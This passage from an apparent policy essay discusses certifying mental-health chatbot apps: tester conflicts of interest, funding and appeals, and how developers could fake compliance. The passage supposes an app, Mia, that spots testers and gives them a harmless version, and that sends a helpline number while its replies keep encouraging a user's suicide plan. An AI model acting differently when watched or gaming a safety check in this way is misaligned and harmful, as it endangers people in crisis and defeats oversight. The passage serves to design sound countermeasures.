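AI testing could have similar conflicts of interest. In *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*, Knysh and Pohrebniak (2026) devised a 65-point score for how well apps help people in crisis and tried it on six commercial products. One of the two researchers works for a company that makes a mental-health app. People who work for app makers know the products well, but they should not set the pass mark alone, because a standard that suits their employer could keep out its competitors.

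App stores and payment companies could pay testers from a common fund and assign one to each app at random, so that developers could not choose the most lenient. A single certifier could shut a lawful app out of every store and bank that relied on it, so developers would need an independent appeal. The certifier LegitScript can refuse a business that may harm LegitScript's reputation, but that criterion is too vague for deciding whether an app may reach its customers.

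### How developers could fake compliance

The simplest way to cheat a safety test is to recognise the tester. Illegal pharmacies learned to turn away test buyers, and some apps have shown store reviewers a harmless version. Mia's makers could spot testers by watching for new users who mention suicide in their first few messages. Testers can respond by keeping accounts for weeks and chatting about ordinary things first, but each test then takes longer.

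A developer could also add something that only looks like a safeguard. Mia would pass a test that looked only for a helpline number by sending one whenever a user typed "suicide", even if the replies that followed continued to encourage the plan. Testers have to read those replies too, as Liao and colleagues' marker did.

Mia's makers might also get one app certified and send users to another. A bank or store could guard against this by checking that the exact web address or app it serves is on the certifier's list, and covert testers could follow the links customers receive. If they caught the makers cheating, the certifier could withdraw approval from every app the makers had declared. This would matter most to developers with other products to protect, since someone with a single app could try again under a friend's name.
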